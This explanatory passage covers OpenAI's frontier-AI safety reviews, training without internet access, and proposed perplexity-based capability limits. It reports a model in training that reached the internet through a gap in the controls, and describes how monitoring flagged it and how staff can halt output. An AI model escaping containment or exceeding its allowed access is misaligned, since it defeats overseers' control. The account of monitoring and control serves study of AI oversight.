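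By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and it uses its strongest models to look for ways a model could escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. They had needed a way to stop a model on 20 September, when one in training reached the internet through a gap in the controls. This time the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

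Reviewing safety before training follows the chemical engineers' advice to look for hazards before building the plant. At that stage, an engineer has drawings and can remove a hazardous tank from the design. The people reviewing a training run have only a plan for producing a model. They can refuse to start the run, limit what the model can access, or pause at intervals to test it, but the plan doesn't list the abilities the model will have.

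OpenAI's leaders have since proposed agreed limits on capability. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, explains that OpenAI's leaders would base the limits mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it rises and falls with the average loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Because perplexity reflects an average, it might also hardly change when a model acquires a dangerous skill.
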